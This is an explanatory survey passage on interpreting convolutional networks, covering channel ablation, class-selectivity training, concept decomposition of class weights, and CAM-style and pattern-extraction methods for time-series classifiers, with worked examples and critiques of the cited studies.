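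Other results in the paper supported this. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they can only memorize, lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and data, the five that did best on new images were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Batch normalization made networks more robust to ablation and their channels less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even harm a network, and that studying those units to understand the network could be misleading. They noted that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features, so the result may not apply to a channel that detects beds or trees.

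### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed with these measurements but objected to judging importance by overall accuracy. They removed single channels from AlexNet and ResNet-18 and recorded the change in accuracy for each class. They tested two versions of each network, one trained on ImageNet and one on 365 kinds of scene.

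Removing a bed detector from the last convolutional layer of the scene AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Overall accuracy barely changed because a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall detector lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in this layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while no single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

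Even for a channel with no special role, the largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will be above zero, because removing the channel affects some classes more than others. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test on random directions, produced by the same kind of rotation as in Network Dissection. Removing a channel reduced accuracy on the most affected class more than removing a random direction did. This comparison is better evidence of specialization than the individual drops.

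They also compared the damage with several properties of each channel in the scene AlexNet:

- More selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, as in the earlier study, but more damage to their worst-hit class.
- Channels with a higher IoU for some concept also did more damage to their worst-hit class, though the relationship was weaker. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a concept channel contributes to many classes, as a bed detector does to bedrooms and hostels.
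- Channels whose filter weights had a larger total size (the sum of their absolute values) did more damage on both measures.

In a further test, a simple classifier predicted which class would be hurt most by removing a channel. It was trained on three AlexNets with different random starts and tested on two others. It was right 38.67% of the time when given a channel's IoU with every concept, and 38.08% of the time when given the channel's selectivity for every class. Both are good results with 365 classes to choose from. The two test networks have 512 channels in this layer between them, so the difference is only three channels, which is weak evidence that either measure is better.

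Several channels can share a role, which also affects the result of removing only one. Zhou and colleagues removed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, this accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing random channels made almost no difference.

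Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) looked for such stand-ins in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*. They generated an image that strongly activates one channel and measured the share of channels in the same layer that responded to it even more strongly. In a small CIFAR-10 network, selective channels had more of these potential substitutes than unselective ones, particularly in the early layers, which fits the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues had found there. A VGG-16 trained on ImageNet showed no such relationship. The share of stronger responders is a rough measure of substitution, because channels that routinely reach much higher values than others will exceed the target channel on almost any image.

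### Training with and against selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation can't settle whether networks need selective channels. It shows only what happens when a channel disappears from a network that learned to work with it, and if several channels do the same job, removing one may show nothing. They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

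$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged first within each convolutional layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy up to a point. With α = −1, mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22 and test accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. With α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the extra term. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity was below about 0.10.

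Two networks trained on CIFAR-10 gained no accuracy from lower selectivity, but lost little. A ResNet-20 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and lost about 2 points when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG-16 lost 0.5 points at a fifth of its usual selectivity. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting tested, and with α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy was only about 25%.

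A network could reduce the penalty without losing its class selectivity by spreading that selectivity over combinations of channels, as the rotation experiment did by hand. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the layers of penalised and ordinary networks with a measure that ignores rotations. A penalised network differed more from an ordinary one than from another penalised one, so the penalty had done more than rotate the layers. They also searched each layer for the most selective combinations of channels, and these too became less selective as the penalty grew.

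The last two convolutional layers were an exception in the second check. Their best combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. CAM uses these layers, and Network Dissection finds most object detectors in them. The class preferences there may have moved off the individual channels without disappearing, so this result is close to that of the earlier rotation experiment.

Class selectivity is also a poor proxy for concept selectivity. Suppose a perfect tree detector has a mean activation of 1 in 183 of 365 scene classes and 0 in the rest. If we compare one of those 183 classes with the other 364, whose average is 0.5, the detector's class selectivity is only (1 − 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or 0.33. A network could therefore have many concept detectors but low class selectivity. The 2020 study shows that a network can classify well without strongly class-selective channels, but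 an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has.

### Twenty channels for "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class test from single channels to groups, using conv5_3 of the VGG-16 in which channel 150 detects airplanes. They removed channels without retraining the network. For each class, they ranked the 512 channels by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on training images, then removed groups of channels and measured the effect on held-out images. They scored each class by balanced accuracy at telling it from all the others.

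The four most important channels for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Channels removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could hardly recognize a ski resort without the top 20 channels, but it did almost as well as before with only those 20. Across the 365 classes, removing each class's 20 most important channels left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced the full network's average accuracy by only 3.6 points.

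Balanced accuracy makes the fall look smaller than it is. If the network's answer counts as "ski resort" only when that class has the highest score, false alarms are very rare, so a balanced accuracy of 81.4% means the network recognizes about 63 of every 100 ski resorts. With four channels removed, it would recognize about 28, and with 20 removed, about 7.

Removing the top 20 channels lowered overall accuracy by 0.7 points. Getting every ski resort image wrong would account for at most 0.27 points of that drop, so accuracy must have fallen on other classes too, though not by much on average. The bottom row of the table shows that the 20 channels that are nearly enough to recognise ski resorts are useless for most other scenes.

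This is good evidence that the network depends on a small set of channels for each class. The evidence that it depends on their labelled concepts is less direct, because Bau and colleagues chose the channels by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and looked at the labels afterwards. The snow and mountain labels are convincing for ski resorts, but that is one class. Bau and colleagues also counted, for every channel in the layer, how many classes had it among their four most important channels. Channels important to many classes matched their concepts better, by IoU, than channels important to one class or none.

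Part of that link could come from the concepts themselves. A channel for something common, such as trees, helps identify many scenes, and the limits on IoU described earlier favour concepts that cover about as many pixels as the channel's mask. A channel could detect a rare concept equally well and still have a low IoU and only one class that depends on it.

Attacks on the classifier also provide some evidence that it relies on these channels. Bau and colleagues changed photographs imperceptibly so that the network gave a chosen wrong answer, such as "bedroom" for a ski resort. In that example, activations fell in the snow, mountain, house and tree channels, and rose in the bed, head and sofa channels where the picture had no such objects. Across 1,000 attacked images, the channels that changed most were the ones ablation had identified as important to the true class and the wrong one.

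### Trees and doors in a generator

Bau and colleagues ran a stricter test of the labels on a network that generates pictures of churches. They selected channels by their labels and then measured the effect of changing them. They worked on the network's fourth layer, which has 512 channels on an 8×8 grid.

They ranked these channels by IoU with "tree" and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed as they were, and where a tree had covered part of a building, walls and windows appeared in its place. The tree channels therefore help produce trees, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other channels must produce trees as well.

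Adding an object worked less uniformly. Bau and colleagues took the 20 channels that best matched "door" and raised each one, at a chosen position, to its activation threshold, the value it exceeds at only 1% of positions. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size and style suited the place. They repeated this at every position in 10,000 pictures and counted the new door pixels. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or in the sky.

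The door channels thus influence whether a door appears, but their effect depends on the surrounding activations. *GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier paper on the same kind of network, found the same dependence on context when it set 20 door channels to a high value at a single position. The paper does not explain how the later layers suppress the signal when a door would be out of place.

The effect of an ablation also depends on context. The 53.3% is an average over pictures, and ablating the same 20 channels can have a larger effect, a smaller one or none on a particular picture.

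### Labels on the parts of a class score

Ablation needs many images to show what a class depends on. In a network with global average pooling, the class score for a single image splits into one term per channel, w_k^c F_k. If Network Dissection has labelled a channel, we can give its term the same label.

In the extended Network Dissection paper, Zhou and colleagues fed the pooled activations of a scene-trained ResNet-152 to linear classifiers for 40 human actions. They ranked the channels by weight times activation for the predicted action, then displayed the top channels with their labels and the regions where they fired. For a photograph correctly classified as "gardening", the top channels were labelled "person", "arm", "plate" and "potted plant". For "fishing", they were labelled "person", "tree", "river" and "water".

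The breakdown can also help explain a mistake. The classifier classified another gardening photograph as "cutting vegetables", and one of its top channels, a table detector, had fired on the ground. A class activation map would have highlighted the ground without showing that the network had treated it as a table.

Channel labels can explain only part of a score, because many channels have no label. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 774 channels of a scene-trained ResNet pass the IoU cut-off for a label. If that is the last layer of ResNet-152, which has 2,048 channels, more than 60% of the terms in the score would have no label.

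A label also describes only a channel's strongest activations, the top 0.5%, whereas F_k adds up all of them. Suppose a channel labelled "plate" has the value 10 at the one node of a 7×7 map where there is a plate, and 0.5 at the other 48. F_k is then 34, of which 24 comes from activations too weak to have counted when the channel was labelled. La Rosa and colleagues found that such weak activations often match nothing more specific than common colours. The label "plate" would therefore be wrong for most of the term, which may be why a plate turned up in the explanation of a gardening scene.

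### Splitting the class weights into concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, avoided labelling single channels. They took the list of all the output weights for one class, w_c, and wrote it as a sum of concept directions and a remainder:

$$w_c = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

Each q is a list with one number per channel that stands for one concept, each s is how much of that concept the class uses, and r is whatever the concepts can't account for. The method has three steps:

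1. For each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, train a classifier that predicts from all the channel values at one position whether the concept is there. Its weights, rescaled to length 1, are the concept's q.
2. For each class, add concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that leaves the smallest remainder. All the s must stay positive, because "sofa" is easier to understand as a reason for "living room" than the absence of an airplane.
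3. For an image with pooled activations a, calculate each concept's contribution, s times the product of q and a. These contributions, the remainder's and the output layer's constant add up to the class score exactly.

Every concept also has its own heatmap, made by applying s and q at each position before pooling. Added together with the remainder's map, these maps give the class activation map, so the method divides CAM's single map among named concepts. (For networks without global average pooling, the averaged gradients of Grad-CAM take the place of w_c. They depend on the image, so each image needs its own decomposition.)

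For a photograph of a topiary garden, "hedge" had the largest share of the score (20.99%), followed by "palm" (7.57%), "tail" (6.60%), "brush" (5.72%), "sculpture" (5.17%), "sheep" (4.53%) and "flower" (3.44%), with a remainder of 45.97%. "Tail" and "sheep" look like errors, although gardeners do cut hedges into animal shapes. For a living room, "wall" had 24.8%, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, with a remainder of 40.2%. In both examples, more than 40% of the score was not assigned to a named concept. An advantage of the method is that it reports this share, which a list of the top labelled channels leaves out.

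Researchers can also use the decomposition of the weights to compare networks. For the class "shoe shop", the concept "shoe" was important in all four networks examined. VGG-16 also relied on "boot" and "price tag", while AlexNet used "glass" and "check-in desk".

A concept's percentage of the class score depends on which other concepts the method has chosen, because concept directions overlap. Suppose a network has two channels, the weights for "ski resort" are (3, 1.5), and the directions for "snow" and "mountain" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The method adds "mountain" first, with s = 3.3, because it leaves the smaller remainder. On an image with pooled activations (2, 1), the class score is 7.5 and "mountain" contributes 7.26, or 97%. When the method then adds "snow", the fit becomes exact, with s = 2.5 for "mountain" and s = 1 for "snow". "Mountain" now contributes 5.5 and "snow" 2, so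 the share of "mountain" drops to 73%, although neither the image nor the network has changed.

A second difficulty is that a classifier for "sofa" learns to use any channels that help it find sofas, including those that respond to living rooms in general. Its direction can then account for part of the "living room" weights even if the network doesn't use sofas themselves to recognize living rooms. The decomposition adds up exactly to the score whether or not the names are right, so the exact sum isn't evidence that they are.

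### Ranking by weight, by contribution and by ablation

These methods offer three ways to decide which channels matter for a class. CAM ranks units by the weight w_k^c to find class-specific units, the contribution w_k^c F_k also accounts for how strongly the channel fires on one image, and ablation measures how the network's predictions change when the channel is turned off. In the following invented example, each can pick a different channel. A network with global average pooling has three channels in its last layer, and it classifies an image as "ski resort", which scores 9.5, over "glacier", which scores 7.5.

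| Channel | Pooled value | Weight for "ski resort" | Contribution to "ski resort" | Contribution to "glacier" | Scores without the channel | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairlift | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 8.5 and 7.5 | Ski resort |
| Snow | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 3.5 and 0 | Ski resort |
| House | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.0 and 7.5 | Glacier |

The chairlift channel has the largest weight, but it barely fires on this image. The snow channel makes the largest contribution, yet removing it doesn't change the network's answer, because the channel adds even more to the score for "glacier". Only removing the house channel makes the network's answer wrong.

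In a network like this one, setting a channel to zero lowers each class score by exactly that channel's contribution to it. The rankings by contribution and by ablation disagree because the answer depends on the difference between scores. The contribution to "ski resort" minus the contribution to "glacier" is 2.5 for the house channel, 1.0 for the chairlift channel and −1.5 for the snow channel, so ranking by this difference puts the house channel, which determines the answer, first.

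Removing one channel at a time can miss channels that the network relies on if they are redundant. If two house channels contributed 1.25 each, removing either would leave the score for "ski resort" at 8.25, and the network would still be right. Removing both would change the answer to "glacier". Removing 20 channels together is therefore more informative than removing each one separately. A ranking built from single removals, like the one for the ski resort, could also place such a pair too low.

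In the original VGG-16, a channel has no single weight per class, and its effect on a score depends on the other channels. Ablation is therefore more reliable for that network, provided that we remove channels in groups and report accuracy for each class. In a network with global average pooling, the difference in contributions better explains a single prediction, because it is exact and doesn't require running the network again.

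## Time series: the input periods that activate a channel

CAM works on time series almost unchanged, because it needs only a network that ends in global average pooling (GAP), whatever the input's dimensions. Network Dissection is harder to apply without outlines of concepts, so Cho and colleagues took the input periods that activate a channel and used an algorithm to group them by shape.

### CAM along the time axis

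*Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Yan and Oates, 2016) compared three networks with eight earlier methods on 44 public data sets. The most successful of the three networks has three convolutional layers with filters 8, 5 and 3 time points long, followed by GAP and a single output layer. It had the lowest or tied-lowest error on 18 of the data sets.

The class activation map for such a network is the image formula with one coordinate instead of two:

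$$M_c(t) = \sum_k w_k^c\, S_k(t)$$

Here S_k(t) is the value of channel k at time t, and w_k^c is the channel's output weight for class c. As before, the values of M_c over all time points add up to the class score. The map is a curve that can be drawn under the signal, and it needs no enlarging because this network has no pooling layers between its convolutions and moves its filters one point at a time. Each value depends on at most 8 + 5 + 3 − 2 = 14 time points, so the curve locates evidence much more precisely than a map from VGG-16, whose receptive fields cover most of the image.

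Wang and colleagues plotted maps for two data sets. On CBF, which has three classes of simple shapes, the map was highest around a sharp drop for one class, at a sharp rise followed by a gradual decline for another, and at a long plateau in the middle for the third. On StarLightCurves, where two of the classes look alike, the map for the smoother class was nearly uniform, while the map for the other was lower over the smooth decline.

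These are a few plotted examples, with no measure of how well the maps match what the network uses. The network made no errors on the CBF test series, so it had found something that separates the classes, but a reader can easily misdescribe it. If the plateau lasts longer than 14 points, no node depends on all of it. The highlight comes from many nodes that each respond to a short, flat, high stretch, and GAP adds them up. "Long plateau" may therefore be a fair description of the class map but wrong for every channel behind it.

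### Which sensor mattered

Many recordings contain several signals, such as the three axes of an accelerometer. Each filter in the first layer of a standard network has weights for every signal and adds up the results, so it outputs a single value per time point. Suppose a filter has a weight of 1 for each of two sensors and outputs 5 at some moment. The sensors could have contributed 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 2 and 3. Later layers and CAM receive only the 5, and CAM produces one curve for the whole recording.

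*dCAM* (Boniol, Meftah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two badminton strokes, a smash and a clear, recorded by a three-axis gyroscope and a three-axis accelerometer. CAM picked out a time window for each stroke but could not show which of the six signals mattered.

The simplest solution is to slide every filter along one signal at a time, which gives a separate curve for each signal. But the network then can't learn features that depend on two signals at once, such as simultaneous peaks. Boniol and colleagues found that this restriction lowered average accuracy on 23 public data sets from 75.8% to 70.1% for a plain convolutional network and from 76.6% to 74.7% for a ResNet.

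Their own method, dCAM, keeps the signals together but changes their order:

1. Build an input with as many rows as there are signals. Every row contains all the signals, shifted by one place from the row before, so each signal occupies each position once. Train a GAP network whose filters cover a whole row.
2. Compute the class activation map, which now has one curve per row and so one per ordering.
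3. Shuffle the signals at random, run the trained network again, and repeat this for 100 shuffles.
4. For each signal d and position p, average the curves of all the rows in which d was at p. Call the result M̄_{d,p}(t).
5. Score each signal at each time point by how much its position affects the map:

$$\text{dCAM}_d(t) = \sigma_p^2\big(\bar M_{d,p}(t)\big)\;\mu\big(\bar M(t)\big)$$

The first factor is the variance over positions. A filter has a fixed weight for each position, so moving an important signal changes the output, while moving an irrelevant one should have little effect. The second factor is proportional to the average over all signals and positions, and it lowers the score at moments that don't matter for the class.

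In an invented example with three signals, A, B and C, the map at some moment is 6 whenever A is in position 1 and 0 otherwise. For A, the averages over the three positions are 6, 0 and 0, with a variance of 8. For B, the average is 0 in position 1, because A can't be there too, and 3 in each of the others, because A is then in position 1 half the time. The variance is 2 for B, and the same for C. The map's average is 2 for all three signals, so A scores four times as high as B or C.

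In this example the ratio grows with the number of signals D as (D − 1)², so with ten signals A would score 81 times as high as the rest. With two signals the ratio is 1. The same tie occurs for any two-signal input, because every row with A first has B second. Both signals therefore have the same averages and variance, so dCAM cannot tell them apart.

To test the maps, Boniol and colleagues made recordings by inserting short patterns into some of the signals, so they knew where the evidence was. In one kind of recording, the presence of the patterns distinguishes the classes, and a network can detect each pattern separately. In the other kind, both classes contain patterns, but two patterns occur at the same moment in only one class. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) for the ResNet versions on recordings made from StarLightCurves.

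| What separates the classes | Signals | CAM | One curve per signal | dCAM | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a pattern | 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Presence of a pattern | 100 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 |
| Timing across signals | 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 |
| Timing across signals | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Boniol and colleagues' claim that dCAM is the only viable solution for recordings with several signals is too strong, because the separate curves do much better in the upper half of the table. For timing across signals, dCAM is the only one of the three that beats random guessing, and only when the network itself classifies well. With 100 signals, the network classified 56% of the recordings correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so dCAM had little evidence to map. Boniol and colleagues suggest counting how many of the shuffled inputs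 the network still classifies correctly. A low share usually means a poor map, though a high share doesn't guarantee a good one.

Like CAM, dCAM combines all the channels of the last layer, so it can show that the accelerometer mattered at the moment of the smash, but not what an individual channel responds to.

### Extracting the periods that activate a channel

Cho and colleagues call their method CPHAP, for "clustered pattern of highly activated period". They tried it on two public data sets. UWave has accelerometer recordings of gestures, each a series of 945 points. HAR has nine smartphone signals of 128 points each, recorded during everyday activities. The method works on any convolutional layer of a trained network and has five steps.

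The first step applies Network Dissection's threshold rule to each channel k of each layer j, but lets 5% of the channel's values over the training data exceed the threshold T, instead of 0.5%:

$$P(a_{j,k} > T_{j,k}) = 0.05$$

A layer with one node per time point has 128 nodes per channel on a HAR series, so about six of them are highly active on average. If only the top 0.5% of activations counted as highly active, the average would be less than one.

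The second step lists the highly active nodes on a given series, and the third traces each of them back to its receptive field. The union of these fields is the highly activated period (HAP):

$$\text{HAP}_{j,k} = \bigcup_{i\,:\,A_{j,k}[i] > T_{j,k}} \text{receptive field}(i)$$

For example, suppose a first-layer filter is three points long and nodes 4, 5 and 9 are above the threshold. Their receptive fields are the time points 3–5, 4–6 and 8–10, so the HAP consists of points 3–6 and 8–10.

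The fourth step groups the collected stretches of signal by shape with a self-organizing map, an 8×8 grid of prototypes that each start as a random stretch of signal. For every training stretch, the algorithm moves the closest prototype and its neighbours on the grid a little toward that stretch. After training, each stretch belongs to the group of its closest prototype, and neighbouring groups have similar shapes. Cho and colleagues also tried three other clustering methods. They preferred the self-organizing map because the average of each group seemed to represent its members well, and because the grid layout might help to explain a channel's role.

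The definition of a HAP doesn't quite match the clustering, because a union of receptive fields can have any length, while the prototypes in a grid all have the same length. Cho and colleagues train one grid per layer because receptive fields differ in length between layers, and they report one pattern length for each layer, so each grid probably groups single receptive fields rather than whole periods.

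The fifth step averages each group to get its pattern and uses the variance at each time point as the pattern's uncertainty. If a group contains the stretches (0, 4, 1), (0, 6, 1) and (0, 8, 1), its pattern is (0, 6, 1) and its variance is (0, 2.7, 0), because the peaks occur at the same position but differ in height. When a new series activates the channel, the method finds the closest pattern and plots it over the signal, with a band showing the uncertainty. In the test examples that Cho and colleagues plotted, new signals departed from their patterns at places where the training stretches had also varied a lot.

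Cho and colleagues suggest that a user can tell from this whether a new stretch is common or unusual. That needs care, because the grid assigns every stretch to its closest group, however far away. The band also measures how much the members of a group differ from each other, not how reliably the channel responds to the pattern, and a group with few members could have a very narrow band.

All the channels of a layer share one grid, so each pattern belongs to the layer rather than to a single channel. In the second layer of the network trained on UWave, the input periods that activated channel 1 fell into eight of the 64 groups (3, 9, 10, 11, 12, 16, 17 and 18), which are close together on the grid. This method therefore matches a channel to a family of related shapes, whereas Network Dissection would label it with one word.

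### How long the patterns are

The length of a pattern follows from the structure of the network. Let R be the receptive field of a layer, k the length of its filters, and J the number of input points between neighbouring nodes of the layer below. Then

$$R_l = R_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,J_{l-1}$$

starting from R = 1 and J = 1 at the input. If every filter moves one point at a time, J stays at 1 and each layer simply adds its filter length minus one.

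For a ResNet with nine convolutional layers, Cho and colleagues report pattern lengths of 15, 25, 31, 45, 55, 61, 75, 85 and 91. Filters of length 15, 11 and 7, applied in that order three times, give these lengths. The last two columns of the table show how much of a series one such pattern would cover.

| Layer | Filter length | Pattern length | Share of 128 points (HAR) | Share of 945 points (UWave) |
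|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 12% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 11 | 25 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 7 | 31 | 24% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | 35% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 11 | 55 | 43% | 5.8% |
| 6 | 7 | 61 | 48% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 15 | 75 | 59% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 11 | 85 | 66% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 7 | 91 | 71% | 9.6% |

In the workshop version of their paper, Cho and colleagues list a ResNet with filters of length 15, 11 and 9, whose patterns are up to 97 points long. With filters of length 8, 5 and 3, the longest pattern is 40 points. They recommend long filters for slow trends and short ones for signals with complex oscillations.

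Their other network has three convolutional layers, and pooling makes its receptive fields grow much faster. On UWave, the filters are 15, 11 and 7 points long and the pooling layers cover 8, 8 and 4 nodes. If each pooling window starts where the last one ended, the receptive field is 15 points after the first convolution and 22 after the first pooling, where J becomes 8. The second convolution increases the receptive field to 22 + 10 × 8 = 102 points. The second pooling increases it to 158 and raises J to 64. After the third convolution, it is 158 + 6 × 64 = 542 points, more than half of the series.

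The UWave series are probably three signals laid end to end, since Boniol and colleagues list a UWave data set with three signals of 315 points each, and 3 × 315 = 945. If so, a full receptive field of 542 points always crosses from one axis into another. A pattern from that layer would join the end of the movement along one axis to the start of the next, so it would be a mistake to read it as one continuous shape.

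Long receptive fields also make the period less informative. A run of m neighbouring active nodes covers R + m − 1 points, where R is the length of the receptive field. On a HAR series of 128 points, a run of six nodes covers 20 points in the first layer of the ResNet and 96 in the ninth. A period that covers three quarters of the input gives little information about what the channel responds to.

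The analysis by Luo and colleagues implies that much of the 91-point input period has little influence on the node. If all weights are equal, the influence over the nine layers above has a standard deviation of 9.9 points, so about 95% of it falls on the middle 39 points. Trained weights will change this profile, and the ResNet's shortcuts, which skip several layers, probably narrow it further. CPHAP treats all 91 points alike, so a pattern from a deep layer may show mostly signal that barely affects the channel.

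The patterns change with depth, as one would expect. In the first layer, one channel responded to sharp decreases and another to sharp increases. Channels in layers 4 and 5 responded to W-shaped patterns, and channels in layers 7 to 9 responded to slow trends. On one series, the "W" from layer 5 became a "U" in layer 7, which Cho and colleagues attribute to higher layers smoothing complex patterns.

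Averaging could produce part of that smoothing. The stretches (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) both oscillate, but their average is 0.5 everywhere. If both lay on the same slow rise over a long window, they could be grouped together because of the rise, and the group's average would show only the rise, even though the channel might respond to the oscillation. Plotting a few members of each group beside the average would reveal the oscillation.

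### Linking channels to classes

Cho and colleagues also used the patterns to ask which channels matter for which class. They counted how often each channel u responded to each pattern p, and how often each pattern occurred in each class c. They then multiplied the two tables:

$$\text{freq}(u,c) = \sum_p \text{freq}(u,p)\,\text{freq}(p,c)$$

The paper identifies four channel-class pairs as the clearest in the second layer of the UWave network. Channel 27 was associated with class 1 and an inverted concave shape, channel 52 with class 2, channel 19 with class 4 and a convex shape, and channel 10 with class 6 and a "W" shape. On HAR, one class had four strongly associated channels (2, 15, 42 and 57), and another group of five channels fired often for two different classes.

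The multiplication assumes that a channel responds to a pattern equally in every class, which may not be true. Suppose a pattern occurs 100 times in class A and 100 times in class B. Channel 1 fires on it 50 times, only in series of class A, and channel 2 fires on it 50 times, only in series of class B. The product is 5,000 for both channels and both classes, so the table doesn't distinguish the channels, even though each fires in only one class. This can happen because the stretches in one group differ in height and detail, and a channel may exceed its threshold on some and not on others. Counting how often each channel fires in each class would avoid the problem, and the training series have the class labels needed to do this.

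Cho and colleagues conclude that channel 52 "plays a major role" in recognizing class 2, but the frequencies show only that the channel's activation is correlated with the class. CAM's output weights or an ablation, as in the work on scene classifiers, would test whether the class score depends on the channel. The frequency analysis uses neither.

### The perturbation test

Cho and colleagues tested whether the extracted periods matter by altering the rest of the input. If the periods contain what the channel responds to, these changes should have little effect on its activations. They altered between 20% and 100% of the points outside the periods, either replacing them with random values drawn from a normal distribution, reversing their sign or setting them to zero. They then added up the absolute changes in the channel's activations.

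Cho and colleagues compared CPHAP with two alternatives. One was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a value in the network back to the input, dividing it at each layer among the nodes that contributed to it. LRP normally explains a network's output, so they started it from the channel's highly active nodes instead. They then protected the most relevant points, using the same number as CPHAP. The other, "Random", protected no points. The table shows how much less, in per cent, the activations changed with CPHAP than with each alternative on the UWave data.

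| Change | Compared with | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | Random | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Random values | LRP | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Reversed sign | Random | 17.3 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| Reversed sign | LRP | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Zero | Random | 20.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 20.0 | 21.2 |
| Zero | LRP | 5.9 | 2.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

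CPHAP consistently outperforms LRP only when random values replace the points. When the points are set to zero or their signs are reversed, CPHAP's advantage is smaller than its own standard deviation whenever 40% or more of the points change, and LRP did slightly better in two settings. Cho and colleagues accurately describe CPHAP's performance as better or similar in most cases, but more than half of the comparisons with LRP are in the "similar" group.

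CPHAP's advantage over "Random" is larger but less informative, because protecting any points reduces the measured change. A useful baseline would have protected randomly chosen stretches of the same total length. CPHAP's design also gives it an advantage, because it protects the whole receptive field of every highly active node. A node depends only on its receptive field, so those nodes keep exactly the same values however the rest of the input changes, and all the measured change comes from the other nodes.

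The same reasoning may explain why LRP does nearly as well. Relevance propagated from the highly active nodes stays within their receptive fields, so the points with the highest relevance lie mostly inside the highly activated period. When both methods protect the same number of points, they probably protect many of the same ones.

The test also doesn't cover the patterns, which are what a user sees. One could check whether a channel responds to a "W" by giving the network the average "W" as input and measuring the activation. One could also collect "W" shapes from the whole data set and count how many fail to activate the channel. Without this second check, the patterns share the weakness of labels based on top images. A channel with a "W" pattern might respond to any sharp minimum, and show a "W" only because that is where sharp minima occur in these gestures.

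### Several sensors and the order of patterns

A year later, in *Interpreting Internal Activation Patterns in Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Finding Prototypes*, the same group (Cho, Chang and colleagues, 2021) again extracted highly activated periods without hand-made outlines, now calling them "prototypes of temporally activated patterns". Slides from a seminar by Chang (2024) list this paper next to one about concepts represented across the network, a problem that patterns for single channels don't address.

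Like CAM, CPHAP doesn't identify which of several sensors activated a channel. A highly activated period is a set of time points, and in HAR a node's receptive field covers all nine signals at those times. In *MTS2Graph*, Younis, Hakmeh and Ahmadi (2023) extended the method to identify the responsible signals. They train a convolutional network on all the signals, then run it on every possible combination of them, setting the others to zero. For each combination, they extract the highly activated periods with the same 5% rule.

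Suppose a node needs a value above 6 to count as highly active, and two signals contribute 4 each. Either signal alone leaves the node below the threshold, but together they bring it to 8, so the method attributes the period to the pair. If one signal contributed 7, it would be enough alone. The method can therefore separate joint effects from single ones, which CAM and CPHAP cannot do. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, from 3 for two signals to 511 for the nine in HAR and 131,071 for the 17 sensors of PAM, another activity data set. Setting a signal to zero can also produce an input unlike any in the training data, so the network's response to it may not reflect what the network does on real recordings.

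Younis and colleagues group the periods with K-shape, a clustering method that compares shapes regardless of shifts in time. This works better here than comparing periods point by point, as CPHAP does, because neighbouring active nodes produce copies of the same period shifted by one point. Cho and colleagues had also tried K-shape but decided against it.

The main addition is a graph that records the order of the patterns. Each node is a pattern, and an arrow from one to another shows how often the second followed the first. The first layer responded to patterns 29, 25 and 10 in one UWave recording and to 24, 31 and 25 in a recording from a different class. Pattern 25 occurs in both but at a different place in the sequence, and the last step of a GAP network does not use this order.

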